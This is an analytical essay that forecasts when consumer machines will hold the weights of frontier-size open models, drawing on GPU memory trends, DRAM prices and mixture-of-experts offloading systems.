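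Memory per dollar has also stalled. The GTX Titan cost $167 per gigabyte and the RTX 5090 $62, so the memory a dollar bought doubled about every eight years. But the RTX 3090 already cost $62 per gigabyte in 2020, and since then the launch price per gigabyte has fallen only in inflation-adjusted terms. The price also covers the graphics processor, which improved enormously over those years.

### Why capacity can stand still while density rises

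DRAM density more than doubled between the 1x node of about 2017 and the 1b node, which began in late 2022. But the best gaming card had 24 gigabytes of memory from 2018 until 2025. Capacity could stay flat while density rose because of how graphics memory connects to the processor.

Each memory chip on a card has a 32-bit connection of its own, and the bus width is the total of those connections. A 384-bit bus therefore has room for 12 chips. Designers can also put two chips on each connection, usually on opposite sides of the board, which makes 24. This gives

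capacity = (bus width / 32) × chips per connection × gigabytes per chip.

The RTX 4090 has twelve 32-bit memory controllers, each connected to one 2-gigabyte chip, for a total of 24 gigabytes. The RTX 3090 reached the same total with two 1-gigabyte chips per controller.

Widening the bus is expensive because every extra connection takes up space along the edge of the graphics processor, needs its own wires on the board and uses power. All the cards in the table from 2013 to 2022 have a 384-bit bus. Nvidia moved to 512 bits with the RTX 5090 in 2025, and the wider bus accounts for the whole increase in memory from 24 to 32 gigabytes.

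Memory chips come in a few standard capacities, so a small gain in density doesn't produce a chip with slightly more capacity. The Titan RTX and the RTX 5090 both use 2-gigabyte (16-gigabit) chips. When density improves, a memory maker can keep the capacity the same and fit more chips on a wafer, as SK hynix did when it shrank its 16-gigabit DDR5 chip to half its former area. That lowers the cost of each chip, but a card with twelve 2-gigabyte chips still has 24 gigabytes.

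Nvidia's product choices also limit the memory of consumer cards. Its RTX PRO 6000, a professional card from 2025, uses the same graphics processor design and 512-bit bus as the RTX 5090. It has two 3-gigabyte chips on each of the 16 connections, for a total of 16 × 2 × 3 = 96 gigabytes, and sells for several times as much as the gaming card. Nvidia could therefore have built a consumer card with three times the RTX 5090's memory in 2025.

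Nvidia may have made that choice because the 3-gigabyte chips were new, extra memory costs money, and a game written for players with 8-gigabyte cards gains little from 96 gigabytes. But Nvidia also has a strong interest in limiting the gaming card's memory, because businesses pay a large premium for memory and many would buy the cheaper card if it held their models.

Competition could end this arrangement but hasn't yet. AMD's RX 7900 XTX has 24 gigabytes of memory, while its newer RX 9070 XT has only 16. Apple has done more to challenge the arrangement because it has no separate line of accelerators to protect. Its desktop has 16 times the memory of Nvidia's gaming card, but few gamers would consider paying its price.

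### Accelerators in data centres

Data-centre accelerators show how fast memory capacity can grow when customers will pay for it. In 2017 Nvidia's top data-centre card, the V100, had 16 gigabytes, a third more than the 12 on the best gaming card. By 2025 Nvidia's top data-centre card had 270 gigabytes, more than eight times the 32 on the best gaming card.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), from MIT's FutureTech group, measures these trends using the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre cards released between 2007 and 2025. It fits an exponential curve to each quantity, first for all the cards and then for only the most powerful card of each year.

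| Quantity | Growth per year, all cards | Doubling time, all cards | Doubling time, best card each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power at 16 bits | 62.3% | 1.43 years | 1.32 years |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 years | 2.66 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 years | 2.68 years |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.03 years | 3.39 years |
| Power consumption | 4.6% | 15 years | 8.45 years |

Computing power doubled more than twice as often as memory, and smaller transistors were only part of the reason. In 2017 Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers in one step, and they suit AI calculations so well that 16-bit performance jumped. Memory has had no comparable advance, and its biggest improvement came from HBM, which Nvidia adopted in 2016. Memory size grew by about 32% a year among cards with HBM, roughly 14 percentage points faster than among those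 with GDDR, the type that gaming cards use. At the GDDR cards' rate, memory doubles in a little over four years, close to the 4.9 years it takes on gaming cards.

Memory per dollar grew more slowly than memory per data-centre card, because the cards also got larger and more expensive. Nvidia's Blackwell cards join two large processor chips in one package, which the study counts as a single device. The top card used 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 in 2025. Memory per dollar of launch price grew by only 9% a year, doubling about every eight years. For the best card of each year, it grew by 5.8% a year, doubling about every 12 years. Computing power per dollar, by contrast, doubled about every two years.

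Those prices aren't adjusted for inflation, so real progress was somewhat faster. They are also launch prices, which leave out discounts and later increases, and the MIT group had to infer some figures for Nvidia's newest cards from the specifications of multi-card systems, because Nvidia now publishes so little about them. None of this comes close to explaining the gap between two years and eight. The eight-year figure also matches the one for gaming cards, even though the buyers, the prices and the kind of memory are very different.

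### Computing power per dollar

Forecasts about AI hardware often use a much faster trend, the growth in computing performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year between 2023 and 2025, after inflation (90% interval: 36% to 66%). At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

For each quarter, Epoch adds up the performance of the chips sold and divides the total by what buyers paid, so the figure depends on what companies bought as well as what was available. Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell chips came to make up most of the spending. Twelve quarters with one big change of chip generation are weak evidence for a long-term rate. Epoch also values Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what the companies pay their manufacturing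 partners, which makes those chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.

An older estimate, made by Epoch AI in 2022, covers a longer period. It found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across 470 graphics cards released between 2006 and 2021. The doubling time was 2.95 years for the cards with the highest performance per dollar in each month and 2.07 years for those common in machine-learning research. Epoch concluded at the time that a doubling time below two years or above three was implausible.

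The newer estimate of 1.7 years doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. The 2022 estimate weights every card model equally and uses 32-bit calculations, while the 2026 estimate covers only data-centre chips, weights them by sales and includes calculations at any precision.

Whichever figure is right, it measures computing performance, but whether a model fits depends on memory. In Epoch's example, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, in 2025 dollars, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing. The P100 had 16 gigabytes of memory. The B300, which uses the same generation of processor as the GB300, has 270 gigabytes, about 17 times as much. If the GB300's price is a fair guide to the B300's, a dollar buys only about three times as much memory as it did in 2016.

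Epoch no longer compares chips for running models by arithmetic alone. In November 2026 it introduced an index that also includes memory and the links between chips, according to its overview *AI chips*. The index suits data centres, which serve many users from many linked chips, but a home user still has to fit the model into one machine first.

More computing power helps a home machine process long prompts, but it doesn't let 567 gigabytes of weights fit into 32 gigabytes of memory.

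The forecast depends on growth in the memory that consumers can buy in one machine at a price they will pay. The best gaming card's memory capacity has doubled about every five years since 2013, though growth has slowed recently. Before the shortage, memory per dollar took about eight years to double for both gaming cards and accelerators. At five years per doubling, four doublings of capacity would take until 2046. Mistakenly using Epoch's doubling time of 1.7 years would give a date of about 2033.

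## Counting the doublings

In the simple argument, the wait is T × log₂(R/C), and all three quantities now have plausible values. Mistral Large 4's weights fill 567 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and the best gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the card's memory must grow by a factor of 17.7. Four doublings would bring it to 512 gigabytes, which is still 55 short. The exact gap is log₂(17.7), or 4.15 doublings. Cache and overhead would add only 0.02 doublings, so the calculations below leave them out.

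Four values of T are worth trying. AI Impacts found that the price of DRAM halved every 1.5 years between 1957 and 2020, but only every 4.3 years from 2010. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory on Nvidia's data-centre cards doubled every 3.3 years. Patel and colleagues say DRAM density doubled only once in the last decade. Multiplying each value by the 4.15 doublings gives waits of about 6, 18, 14 and 41 years.

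The table repeats the calculation for a 128-gigabyte laptop, for 16-bit weights and for a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Li's central estimate is that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion weights, which comes to 2,538 gigabytes at 4 bits. OpenAI keeps those weights private, so the last two rows give the wait for an open-weight model of the same size.

| Model | Machine | Memory gap (doublings) | Wait at 1.5 years per doubling | At 3.3 years | At 4.3 years | At 10 years |
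|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, 4 bits (567 GB) | 32 GB card | 4.1 | 6 years | 14 years | 18 years | 41 years |
| Mistral Large 4, 4 bits (567 GB) | 128 GB laptop | 2.1 | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years | 21 years |
| Mistral Large 4, 16 bits (2,100 GB) | 32 GB card | 6.0 | 9 years | 20 years | 26 years | 60 years |
| Mistral Large 4, 16 bits (2,100 GB) | 128 GB laptop | 4.0 | 6 years | 13 years | 17 years | 40 years |
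| GPT-5.5, estimated, 4 bits (2,538 GB) | 32 GB card | 6.3 | 9 years | 21 years | 27 years | 63 years |
| GPT-5.5, estimated, 4 bits (2,538 GB) | 128 GB laptop | 4.3 | 6 years | 14 years | 19 years | 43 years |

Counted from late 2026, the dates in the first row range from about 2033 to 2068. The dates depend much more on the doubling time than on the model. At 4.3 years per doubling, replacing Mistral Large 4 with a model more than four times its size adds about nine years. Keeping the same model and increasing the doubling time from 1.5 to 10 years adds 35 years.

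A typical gaming PC with 8 gigabytes is 6.1 doublings short, two more than the card. Apple's 512-gigabyte Mac Studio is only 0.15 of a doubling short, four fewer than the card. Slightly stronger quantisation, averaging about 3.8 bits per weight instead of Epoch AI's 4.3 (0.54 bytes), would fit the model and its cache into 512 gigabytes, but would leave no memory for the operating system.

### What each doubling time measures

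For several decades, a forecaster's choice of rate hardly mattered because density doubled about as often as the price halved. Measures of progress now give different rates, so forecasters have to check what each one holds constant.

The 1.5-year doubling time is an average over six decades, most of them much faster than the present. The 1.5-year column therefore shows what would happen if the old pace returned, and nothing in the recent record suggests that it will. The same is true of the two-year doubling time usually associated with Moore's law, which would give a wait of about eight years.

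The 4.3-year rate is the time it takes for the amount of memory a fixed budget buys to double. AI Impacts converted McCallum's prices to 2020 dollars, so the budget has to rise with inflation. If it doesn't, and inflation is 2.5% a year, each doubling takes about five years. The rate also applies to memory modules, which buyers can't add to a graphics card.

The 3.3-year rate doesn't hold the price fixed at all. It tracks the memory on data-centre cards, which have become far more expensive. We can split the growth into its parts, because rates expressed in doublings per year add up:

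growth in memory per card = growth in price per card + growth in memory per dollar.

For the best data-centre card of each year, the figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues give a growth rate of 0.38 for memory per card, which is the sum of 0.30 for price per card and 0.08 for memory per dollar. Nearly four-fifths of the growth in memory therefore came from customers paying more per card. The 32-gigabyte card's wait is 11 years if calculated from the growth in memory per card, and 51 years if calculated from the growth in memory per dollar.

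A forecast for home machines can easily include this assumption by accident. If gaming cards followed the average data-centre card in both memory and price, a card with 567 gigabytes would arrive in about 14 years, as in the table. It would cost about $13,000, whereas the RTX 5090 launched at $1,999.

The 41-year wait is at the pessimistic end of the range. It assumes that memory density doubles every 10 years, which is probably too slow, since TechInsights' measurements imply a doubling every four to five years. It also assumes a fixed area of silicon, but manufacturers can change how many chips they put in a machine.

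Memory on gaming cards, which none of the four rates measures, doubled about every 4.9 years between 2013 and 2025. At that rate, the wait would be 20 years, until about 2047. This rate is the closest match to the question in the table's first row, although growth since 2018 has been much slower.

Nvidia's professional RTX PRO 6000 already has 96 gigabytes of memory. Selling a gaming card with that much would provide 1.6 of the 4.1 doublings without any new technology. The other 2.6 would need higher-capacity memory chips or a wider bus. The professional card carries 32 memory chips of 3 gigabytes each, and each would have to hold nearly 18 gigabytes to fit Mistral Large 4. If chip capacity kept pace with density, doubling every four to five years, that would take another 10 to 13 years.

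### The same sum as a budget

The forecast can also start from the price of memory. Desktop DDR5 often comes in 64-gigabyte kits, and the 567 gigabytes for Mistral Large 4 would take 8.9 of them. Burke and colleagues found an average kit price of $240 in September 2025, so that much memory would have cost about $2,100. A year later the average was $1,300 to $1,400, and at the midpoint the same memory cost about $12,000.

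Other price records give similar totals. Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* compares average prices from the shopping site PCPartPicker and also lists the cheapest kit on sale. TechRadar's *Last-minute Cyber Monday RAM deals 2026* gives a discounted price from the end of November.

| Date | Price of a 64 GB kit | Cost of 567 GB |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, average | $222 | $2,000 |
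| September 2025, average | $240 | $2,100 |
| August 2026, average | $1,272 | $11,300 |
| August 2026, cheapest | $849 | $7,500 |
| September 2026, average | $1,350 | $12,000 |
| 30 November 2026, on offer | $899 | $8,000 |

The November offer is a discount on one kit, so it should be compared with August's cheapest price. It is $50 higher, which doesn't suggest that prices had started to fall. According to TechRadar, kits of this size had stayed just above $200 for most of the 18 months before the jump, so the low prices of 2025 weren't a brief dip.

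So before the shortage, enough ordinary DRAM for a trillion-weight model cost about as much as one RTX 5090. The main obstacle was giving a processor fast enough access to that much memory in a machine that an ordinary buyer would consider.

An ordinary desktop board has four memory slots. With 64-gigabyte modules they hold 256 gigabytes, less than half of what the model needs. Even with more slots, the model would run slowly, because desktop processors typically read memory over only two channels. Ma and Patterson give about 51 gigabytes a second for a DDR5 module, so two channels provide roughly 100 gigabytes a second. Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion weights per token, or 28 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it could write at most 3.6 tokens a second, compared with the roughly eight that Patel and Wisdom give for comfortable reading.

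Server boards have more memory slots and channels. A processor with 12 channels of the same memory could read about 610 gigabytes a second, which would raise the ceiling to nearly 22 tokens a second. A determined hobbyist could have built such a machine in 2025, but it would have been a server, and the board and processor would have added to the cost.

Fast memory in consumer products cost much more per gigabyte than DDR5 kits. Apple charged $9.62 per gigabyte to upgrade the memory in the 2025 Mac Studio, about 2.6 times the kit price. Holding Mistral Large 4 would have taken eighteen RTX 5090s, which cost about $36,000 at launch prices, 17 times as much as the same amount of DDR5. Most of that money would have paid for the graphics processors, though the buyer mainly wants their memory.

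The shortage has also made DRAM itself an obstacle. But even if prices return to their old level, buyers will only be back where they were in 2025, when memory was cheap but no consumer machine could make good use of 567 gigabytes of it.

### When the requirement grows too

Everything so far assumes that R stays the same. For someone who wants whichever model is newest, suppose instead that R doubles every T_R years and consumer memory every T_C years. The model fits after t years when

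C × 2^(t/T_C) = R × 2^(t/T_R).

Taking logarithms and solving for t gives

t = log₂(R/C) / (1/T_C − 1/T_R).

The denominator is the number of doublings the machine gains on the model each year, so the gap closes only if T_R is longer than T_C.

Suppose the best gaming card keeps doubling its memory every 4.9 years while frontier models double in size only every ten years. The card then gains on the models by 0.204 − 0.1 = 0.104 doublings a year. Closing a gap of 4.15 doublings at that rate takes 40 years, twice as long as for a model of fixed size. By then the card's memory and the newest model's size would both have reached about 9,000 gigabytes.

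When the two rates are close, a small change in either one greatly changes the wait. If models doubled in size every six years instead of every ten, the card would gain only 0.037 doublings a year on them, and the wait would be about 110 years. A forecaster would need to know both rates very precisely to make a useful estimate.

If models double in size every two years, roughly the pace between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 on the central estimates of their sizes, the card gains 0.204 − 0.5 = −0.296 doublings a year, and after ten years the gap would have grown from 4.1 doublings to 7.1. The formula gives −14 years, which means the card never catches up.

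The recent past looks more like the second case. The table below compares three OpenAI models, each with the best gaming card of its time. It assumes 4 bits per weight throughout, although few people ran models that way in 2020.

| Year | Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Best gaming card | Memory gap (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 95 GB | 24 GB | 2.0 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion (unconfirmed) | 972 GB | 24 GB | 5.3 |
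| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion (estimated) | 2,538 GB | 32 GB | 6.3 |

In six years the card's memory grew by 0.4 doublings and the models' size by 4.7. The two later model sizes are uncertain, but they would have to be badly wrong for the gap not to have grown. It would have stayed at two doublings only if GPT-5.5 had about 240 billion weights, well below the 1.5 trillion at the bottom of Li's 90% interval.

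Growth in computing offers another way to guess T_R. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that large AI models' demand for computing doubles every 6 to 10 months. That would be too fast for memory. The computing that training takes is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text. If developers increase both equally, the weights double half as often, every 12 to 20 months. (In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active weights count towards computing, so the link is looser.)

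The three OpenAI models fit that range, with one doubling about every 15 months. At that pace, even memory that doubled every 18 months would fall behind. But most of the growth came before 2023. The fixed-requirement table becomes the better guide again if model sizes level off, but if they keep growing at close to the recent rate, the newest frontier model won't fit on a gaming card.

### Forecasts that others have made

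There seems to be no published forecast that counts memory doublings this way. The closest is *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, which counts doublings of a benchmark score. The score of the best model that a MacBook Pro could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in 24 months. That is 2.23 doublings (log₂ 4.7), and the figure given in the post is one doubling every 10.7 months, compared with 24 months for Moore's law. At the Moore's law rate, the score would have reached only 20.

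This calculation has the same form as the memory forecast, but it counts doublings of a score instead of doublings of memory. The laptop's maximum memory didn't change over the period, so by the count used here there were no doublings. The post attributes the whole gain to software and model design. A doubled score is also harder to interpret, because a model that scores 40 isn't obviously twice as capable as one that scores 20, whereas twice as much memory holds twice as many weights. A score of 47 can also double only once before it approaches 100.

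Epoch AI lists progress in graphics cards as one of several reasons why home users can run increasingly capable models. Its model size limits for the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090 are only about half a doubling apart, which suggests that memory has contributed little. Epoch doesn't project when a card will hold a model of a given size.

In 2023, Patel and Wisdom predicted that laptops wouldn't run models of GPT-4's size within five years. They didn't count doublings, but the formula supports their prediction. If GPT-4 needs 972 gigabytes, a 128-gigabyte laptop is 2.9 doublings short, and its memory would have to double every 1.7 years to close the gap in five. The MacBook Pro's maximum is still 128 gigabytes, so it would now have to double almost three times by May 2028 to prove them wrong.

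## Whether all the weights must sit in fast memory

A model can run without fitting entirely in fast memory, although the forecasts so far assume that it must fit. A program can leave most of the weights on a solid-state drive and load them as needed, a technique called offloading. In 2026 one researcher ran a model with about 750 billion weights this way on a MacBook Air with 24 gigabytes of memory, but it produced less than one token a second. Whether offloading is fast enough depends on how much of the model each token uses and how long the user is willing to wait.

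### How bandwidth limits speed

Writing speed still can't exceed the bandwidth divided by the bytes read per token. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 49 billion weights per token, slightly fewer than Mistral Large 4 uses, reads about 26 gigabytes per token at 4 bits. A dense model with Mistral Large 4's total size would read 567 gigabytes.

| Where the weights are | Bandwidth | Mixture-of-experts, 49 billion active | Dense, same size as Mistral Large 4 |
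|---|---|---|---|
| Unified memory (M5 Max laptop) | 614 GB/s | 23 tokens/s | 1.1 tokens/s |
| Ordinary DRAM, two channels | 100 GB/s | 3.8 tokens/s | 0.18 tokens/s |
| Solid-state drive | 7 GB/s | 0.3 tokens/s | 0.01 tokens/s |

The M5 Max laptop can't hold 567 gigabytes, so the first row shows what a machine with equally fast but much larger memory could do. The dense model is about 21 times slower in every row. It would need 81 seconds for each token if its weights were read from the drive. Offloading a model of this size is worth considering only because the largest open-weight models use a small part of their weights for each token.

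In practice, some of the weights a token needs will be in memory and some on the drive. At eight tokens a second, a comfortable reading speed, each token takes 0.125 seconds. Reading all 26 gigabytes of a token's weights from the M5 Max's memory takes 0.043 seconds. In the remaining time, the drive can deliver about 0.6 gigabytes, so about 98% of the weights for each token must already be in memory. At one token a second, the drive can supply about a quarter of each token's weights.

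### How offloading works

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has its own experts and a router, a small network that scores the experts and picks a few for each token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model on the MacBook Air, has 40 layers with 384 routed experts each, and picks six per layer. An offloading program goes through these steps at every layer:

1. It runs the attention weights and the router, which stay in memory because every token uses them.
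2. It checks which of the chosen experts are in its cache, a part of memory that holds recently used experts.
3. It starts reading the missing experts from the drive and computes with the cached ones in the meantime.
4. It computes with the missing experts once they arrive and keeps them in the cache, usually in place of the experts that have gone unused longest.

The program can't request all 240 experts for a token at once, because each router needs the previous layer's result. Haorui Li (2026), in *DeepInfer-Mac*, approximates the total time as

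time per token = computing time + missing bytes ÷ drive bandwidth − time saved by overlapping the two.

Overlapping loading with computing can't save much time when computing is far quicker than loading. In *FlashMoE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a desktop whose drive reads 7.4 gigabytes a second. Loading an expert took about 3 milliseconds, while computing with it took only 0.16 milliseconds.

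Caching helps because nearby tokens often use the same experts. In one comparison by Kim and colleagues, a cache that discarded the least recently used expert held 73% of the experts requested. Choosing which experts to discard with perfect knowledge of future requests would have raised that to 86% with a cache of the same size. A better discard rule could therefore cut reads from slower memory roughly in half at best, from 27% of requests to 14%, and any further reduction would require a larger cache.

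The program can start reading experts earlier if it predicts which ones the next layer will use. Each layer makes a fairly small change to the running result, so applying the next layer's router to the current result gives a good guess. *In-Depth Analysis on Caching and Pre-Fetching in Mixture of Experts Offloading* (Lin, He and Chen, 2025) found that such guesses were right 84.6% of the time, but the test used one short prompt on an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, which has only eight experts per layer. A wrong guess wastes bandwidth but doesn't change the output, because the program still fetches the right expert afterwards.

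### Offloading to ordinary DRAM

Weights that don't fit on a gaming PC's graphics card can be kept in main memory, but the connection between the two is slow. *DALI* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its speed as 32 gigabytes a second, compared with 936 to 1,000 for the memory on an RTX 3090 or 4090. If the card had to fetch all 26 gigabytes in the example above through that connection for each token, the model would write 1.2 tokens a second. The main processor can read the same weights from main memory about three times as fast, so it often makes sense to do the arithmetic on that processor.

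DALI runs experts on both the CPU and the graphics card. It keeps all the experts in DRAM and copies of some on the graphics card. At each layer, it divides the chosen experts between the two processors to minimize the time until both finish. On average, it generated text 3.97 times as fast as llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models at home, and 1.32 times as fast as the best rival system. DALI changes where the arithmetic happens but not which experts the model uses, so the output should stay essentially the same.

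Lin, He and Chen measured about 3.1 tokens a second for Mixtral 8x7B on an RTX 3090 with offloading to main memory. They had compressed the model's experts to 2 bits, which affects quality.

Other systems gain speed by changing the model's calculations. *MoBiLE* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses half the usual number of experts for each token. If the model's confidence in the result is low, the program discards the token and computes it again with the usual number. This made an early Qwen model 1.72 times as fast, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 64.1% to 60.8%. OLMoE's score fell from 51.5% to 44.8%. The paper calls the loss negligible, which is hard to accept for OLMoE's drop of almost seven points.

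Offloading to DRAM also requires the user to have enough DRAM. *Tideway* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 99% of the machines in the Steam survey had no more than 64 GiB, and even most RTX 5090 owners had no more than that. The cheapest ready-built desktop with 128 GiB cost less than $10,000, but the cheapest with 256 GiB cost about $26,000, and the cheapest with 512 GiB about $41,000. Apple's 512-gigabyte Mac Studio costs $22,299 and has much faster memory, so at late 2026 prices a ready-built PC with that much ordinary DRAM is the worse choice.

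### Running a model from the drive

Storing weights on a solid-state drive costs less than storing them in memory. DeepInfer-Mac, the system on the MacBook Air, keeps most of its model's weights on the drive. The model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, has 748.5 billion weights. Li compressed most of them to between 2 and 4 bits each, so the files take up 338 GiB on the laptop's internal drive. About 7.6 GiB of weights stay in memory, along with a 4.5 GiB cache that can hold only 2% of the routed experts.

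In three short requests, the laptop generated 0.21 to 0.72 tokens a second. The first token took 27 to 65 seconds. Li then tested the scheduling separately, starting each run with the same experts in the cache. The laptop generated 0.77 tokens a second when it did everything in sequence, 0.92 when it computed with cached experts during reads, and 1.11 when it also predicted the next layer's experts. All three versions produced the same tokens.

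Compressing the weights changes the output, but nobody has properly measured by how much. The compressed model's top-ranked token matched text from DeepSeek's online service for 123 of 141 tokens, but the service was running an earlier version of the model. The mismatches could come from the compression, the different version or both.

*PagedMoE* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is considerably faster, at 5.7 tokens a second, with a smaller model and more memory. It ran Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion weights. The graphics card handled the parts that every token uses, the main processor computed the experts, and 24 GiB of DRAM served as the cache. At 4 bits per weight, the cache could hold about an eighth of the routed experts, yet it supplied 57% of the expert data. The system still had to read 1.53 GiB from the drive per token, and waiting for those reads took almost half the time.

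PagedMoE can read less data by varying the number of bits for each expert. The router gives each chosen expert a score that determines how much it contributes to the result, so the system can load the less important ones at lower precision. But storing separate 2-bit and 4-bit copies cut the share of requests that the cache could serve from 57% to 35% at the same average precision, because a cached 2-bit copy is useless when the next token needs 4 bits. PagedMoE instead stores each expert in layers, with one bit of every weight in each layer. If the first two bits are in the cache, the program only has to fetch the next two.

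At an average of 2.5 bits, this raised the speed to 8.9 tokens a second. It changes the output, but quality stayed close to that of an ordinary 4-bit version on the Qwen3.5 tasks the researchers tried.

*The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a seemingly much better result. Its system, Edge0, runs a 35-billion-weight Qwen model at 20.4 tokens a second on a Mac mini with 24 gigabytes of memory, using 2.9 GiB. The model's file is 19.5 gigabytes, so this appears to be a nearly sevenfold saving.

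However, the 2.9 GiB covers only the memory the program reserves for itself. The operating system also keeps copies of recently read files in free memory, and the Mac mini has room for most of the model. Turning off Edge0's prediction lowered the speed there only from 20.4 to 19.9 tokens a second, which suggests that few reads had to wait for the drive. On a MacBook with 16 gigabytes of memory, where the file can't fit, Edge0 ran at 6.4 tokens a second, or 3.5 without prediction. The MacBook also has an older and slower chip, so memory doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the Mac mini result isn't good evidence that a machine with 3 gigabytes of memory could run this model at 20 tokens a second.

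Edge0 also changes the model itself. In 32 of its 40 layers, a small added network picks the experts one token in advance, and the model uses those picks even where its own router would have chosen differently. The program can therefore start reading the experts' weights early and never has to correct a wrong guess. Edge0 uses four experts per layer instead of eight. To recover the lost quality, the researchers trained a small set of extra weights on about two million examples. Edge0 averaged 79.2 on five benchmarks, compared with 83.2 for the original model at 16 bits. The largest loss was on AIME 2026, a maths competition, where the score fell from 92.7 to 86.6.

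### Why long prompts are slow

Offloading works worst when the model reads a prompt. A single token uses a few experts per layer, but the tokens of a long prompt together use almost all of them. Kim and colleagues found that a 32-token prompt used 47% of the experts and a 256-token prompt used 67%. On the MacBook Air, the first word of the answer to a 3,764-token prompt took 309 seconds to appear.

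The usual caching rule also fails when a program reads a long prompt in chunks and sends each chunk through all the layers in order. If memory holds less than half of the experts, those from later layers push out those from earlier layers, so each layer's experts are gone by the time the next chunk needs them. Wang and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek V4 Flash at 4 bits (155 GiB) on a PC with an RTX 5090 and 64 GiB of main memory. The main memory could hold 44% of the experts, but existing systems still read 86–99% of the expert data from the drive.

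Their system, Tideway, keeps some experts in fast memory until the entire prompt has been processed, which cut the share to 52%. Across tests with three models, it produced the first token 2.4 times as fast as the fastest existing system. The improvement matters most for coding agents, which repeatedly read files and test results as they work.

### What counts as usable

A chatbot that answers directly only needs to write as fast as the user reads. Reasoning models need to be faster, because the user also has to wait for their intermediate steps. An answer of 20,000 tokens, the average for some of these models, takes 5.6 hours at one token a second and 42 minutes at eight.

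The table applies the same length to the systems above, assuming that their speed stays constant.

| System and model | Machine | Tokens per second | Time for 20,000 tokens | Change to the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfer-Mac, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (748 billion weights) | 24 GB MacBook Air | 0.21–0.72 | 8–26 hours | Compression to 2–4 bits; effect unclear |
| Mixtral 8x7B, offloaded to DRAM | PC with RTX 3090 | 3.1 | 1.8 hours | Experts compressed to 2 bits |
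| PagedMoE, Qwen3.5 (397 billion) | PC with 24 GiB cache | 5.7 | 58 minutes | 4-bit compression only |
| PagedMoE, varied precision | PC with 24 GiB cache | 8.9 | 37 minutes | Small loss on most tasks |
| Edge0, Qwen3.6 (35 billion) | 16 GB MacBook | 6.4 | 52 minutes | New routing, half the experts; about 4 points lower |
| Edge0, Qwen3.6 (35 billion) | 24 GB Mac mini | 20.4 | 16 minutes | The same |

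Whether an hour per answer is acceptable depends on the task. Someone with a hard question and private documents might leave a computer running overnight. But an agent that needs 30 such answers in a row would take more than a day even at 5.7 tokens a second. With DeepInfer-Mac it would take one to five weeks, so the model can run on a laptop, but too slowly for most purposes.

### Why data centres need less memory per token

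Data centres use each read of the weights for many users' requests at once, which is called batching. With a dense model and a batch of 256 requests, each token accounts for 1/256 of the reading.

Mixture-of-experts models benefit less at first, because different requests need different experts. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, as compressed for the MacBook Air, each token uses 240 experts, which take up about 3.3 GiB, plus the 7.6 GiB of weights that stay in memory. Serving a single user therefore requires reading almost 11 GiB per token from memory or the drive.

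Suppose each of B tokens picks its experts independently and all experts are equally popular. The share of experts that at least one token needs is then

1 − (378/384)^B.

Generating 256 tokens together uses 98% of the experts, so the system has to read about 212 GiB, including the shared weights. That is 0.8 GiB per token, a thirteenth of the amount read at home. With 4,096 requests, it falls to 0.05 GiB per token, about 1/200 of the amount at home. In practice, some experts are used more often than others, which changes the exact figures but not the pattern.

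Data-centre users also share memory capacity. On the laptop, the 338 GiB of files serves one person. In a data centre with 4,096 simultaneous users, the same files would take up less than 0.1 GiB per user, plus each user's KV cache. A home user has to pay for all the memory and leaves it idle most of the day.

Small batches at home help much less because few of their tokens share experts. Ten tokens that pick experts independently would use 14.6% of them, compared with 15.6% if there were no overlap. Someone who runs ten tasks at once can share the 7.6 GiB of common weights among them but still has to fetch nearly ten times as many experts as for one task.

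Li also points out that a data centre can keep the experts on many chips and send each token's small intermediate results to the chips that hold the experts it needs. The laptop instead has to move the much larger experts to its single graphics processor.

Epoch AI combined chip sales with its November 2026 Inference Performance Index, which counts memory and links between chips as well as computing capacity. Epoch found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. That growth includes sales of many more chips, which don't help a home user with one machine.

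### What offloading does to the memory gap

In the original argument, R is a single number of gigabytes, but with offloading it depends on the speed the user wants. A PC with an RTX 5090 and 64 gigabytes of main memory has 96 gigabytes in total. That is about a sixth of what the weights of Mistral Large 4 need at 4 bits, so the PC is 2.6 doublings short.

The cache in PagedMoE held a slightly smaller share of the experts and supplied 57% of the data. If the PC did equally well with Mistral Large 4, it would have to read from the drive about 12 of the 28 gigabytes that each token uses. At 7 gigabytes a second, that takes 1.7 seconds, so the PC could generate at most about 0.6 tokens a second, and a 20,000-token answer would take at least nine and a half hours. This estimate is rough, because Mistral's experts may repeat more or less often than Qwen's. But it suggests that someone who can wait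 overnight doesn't need any more doublings.

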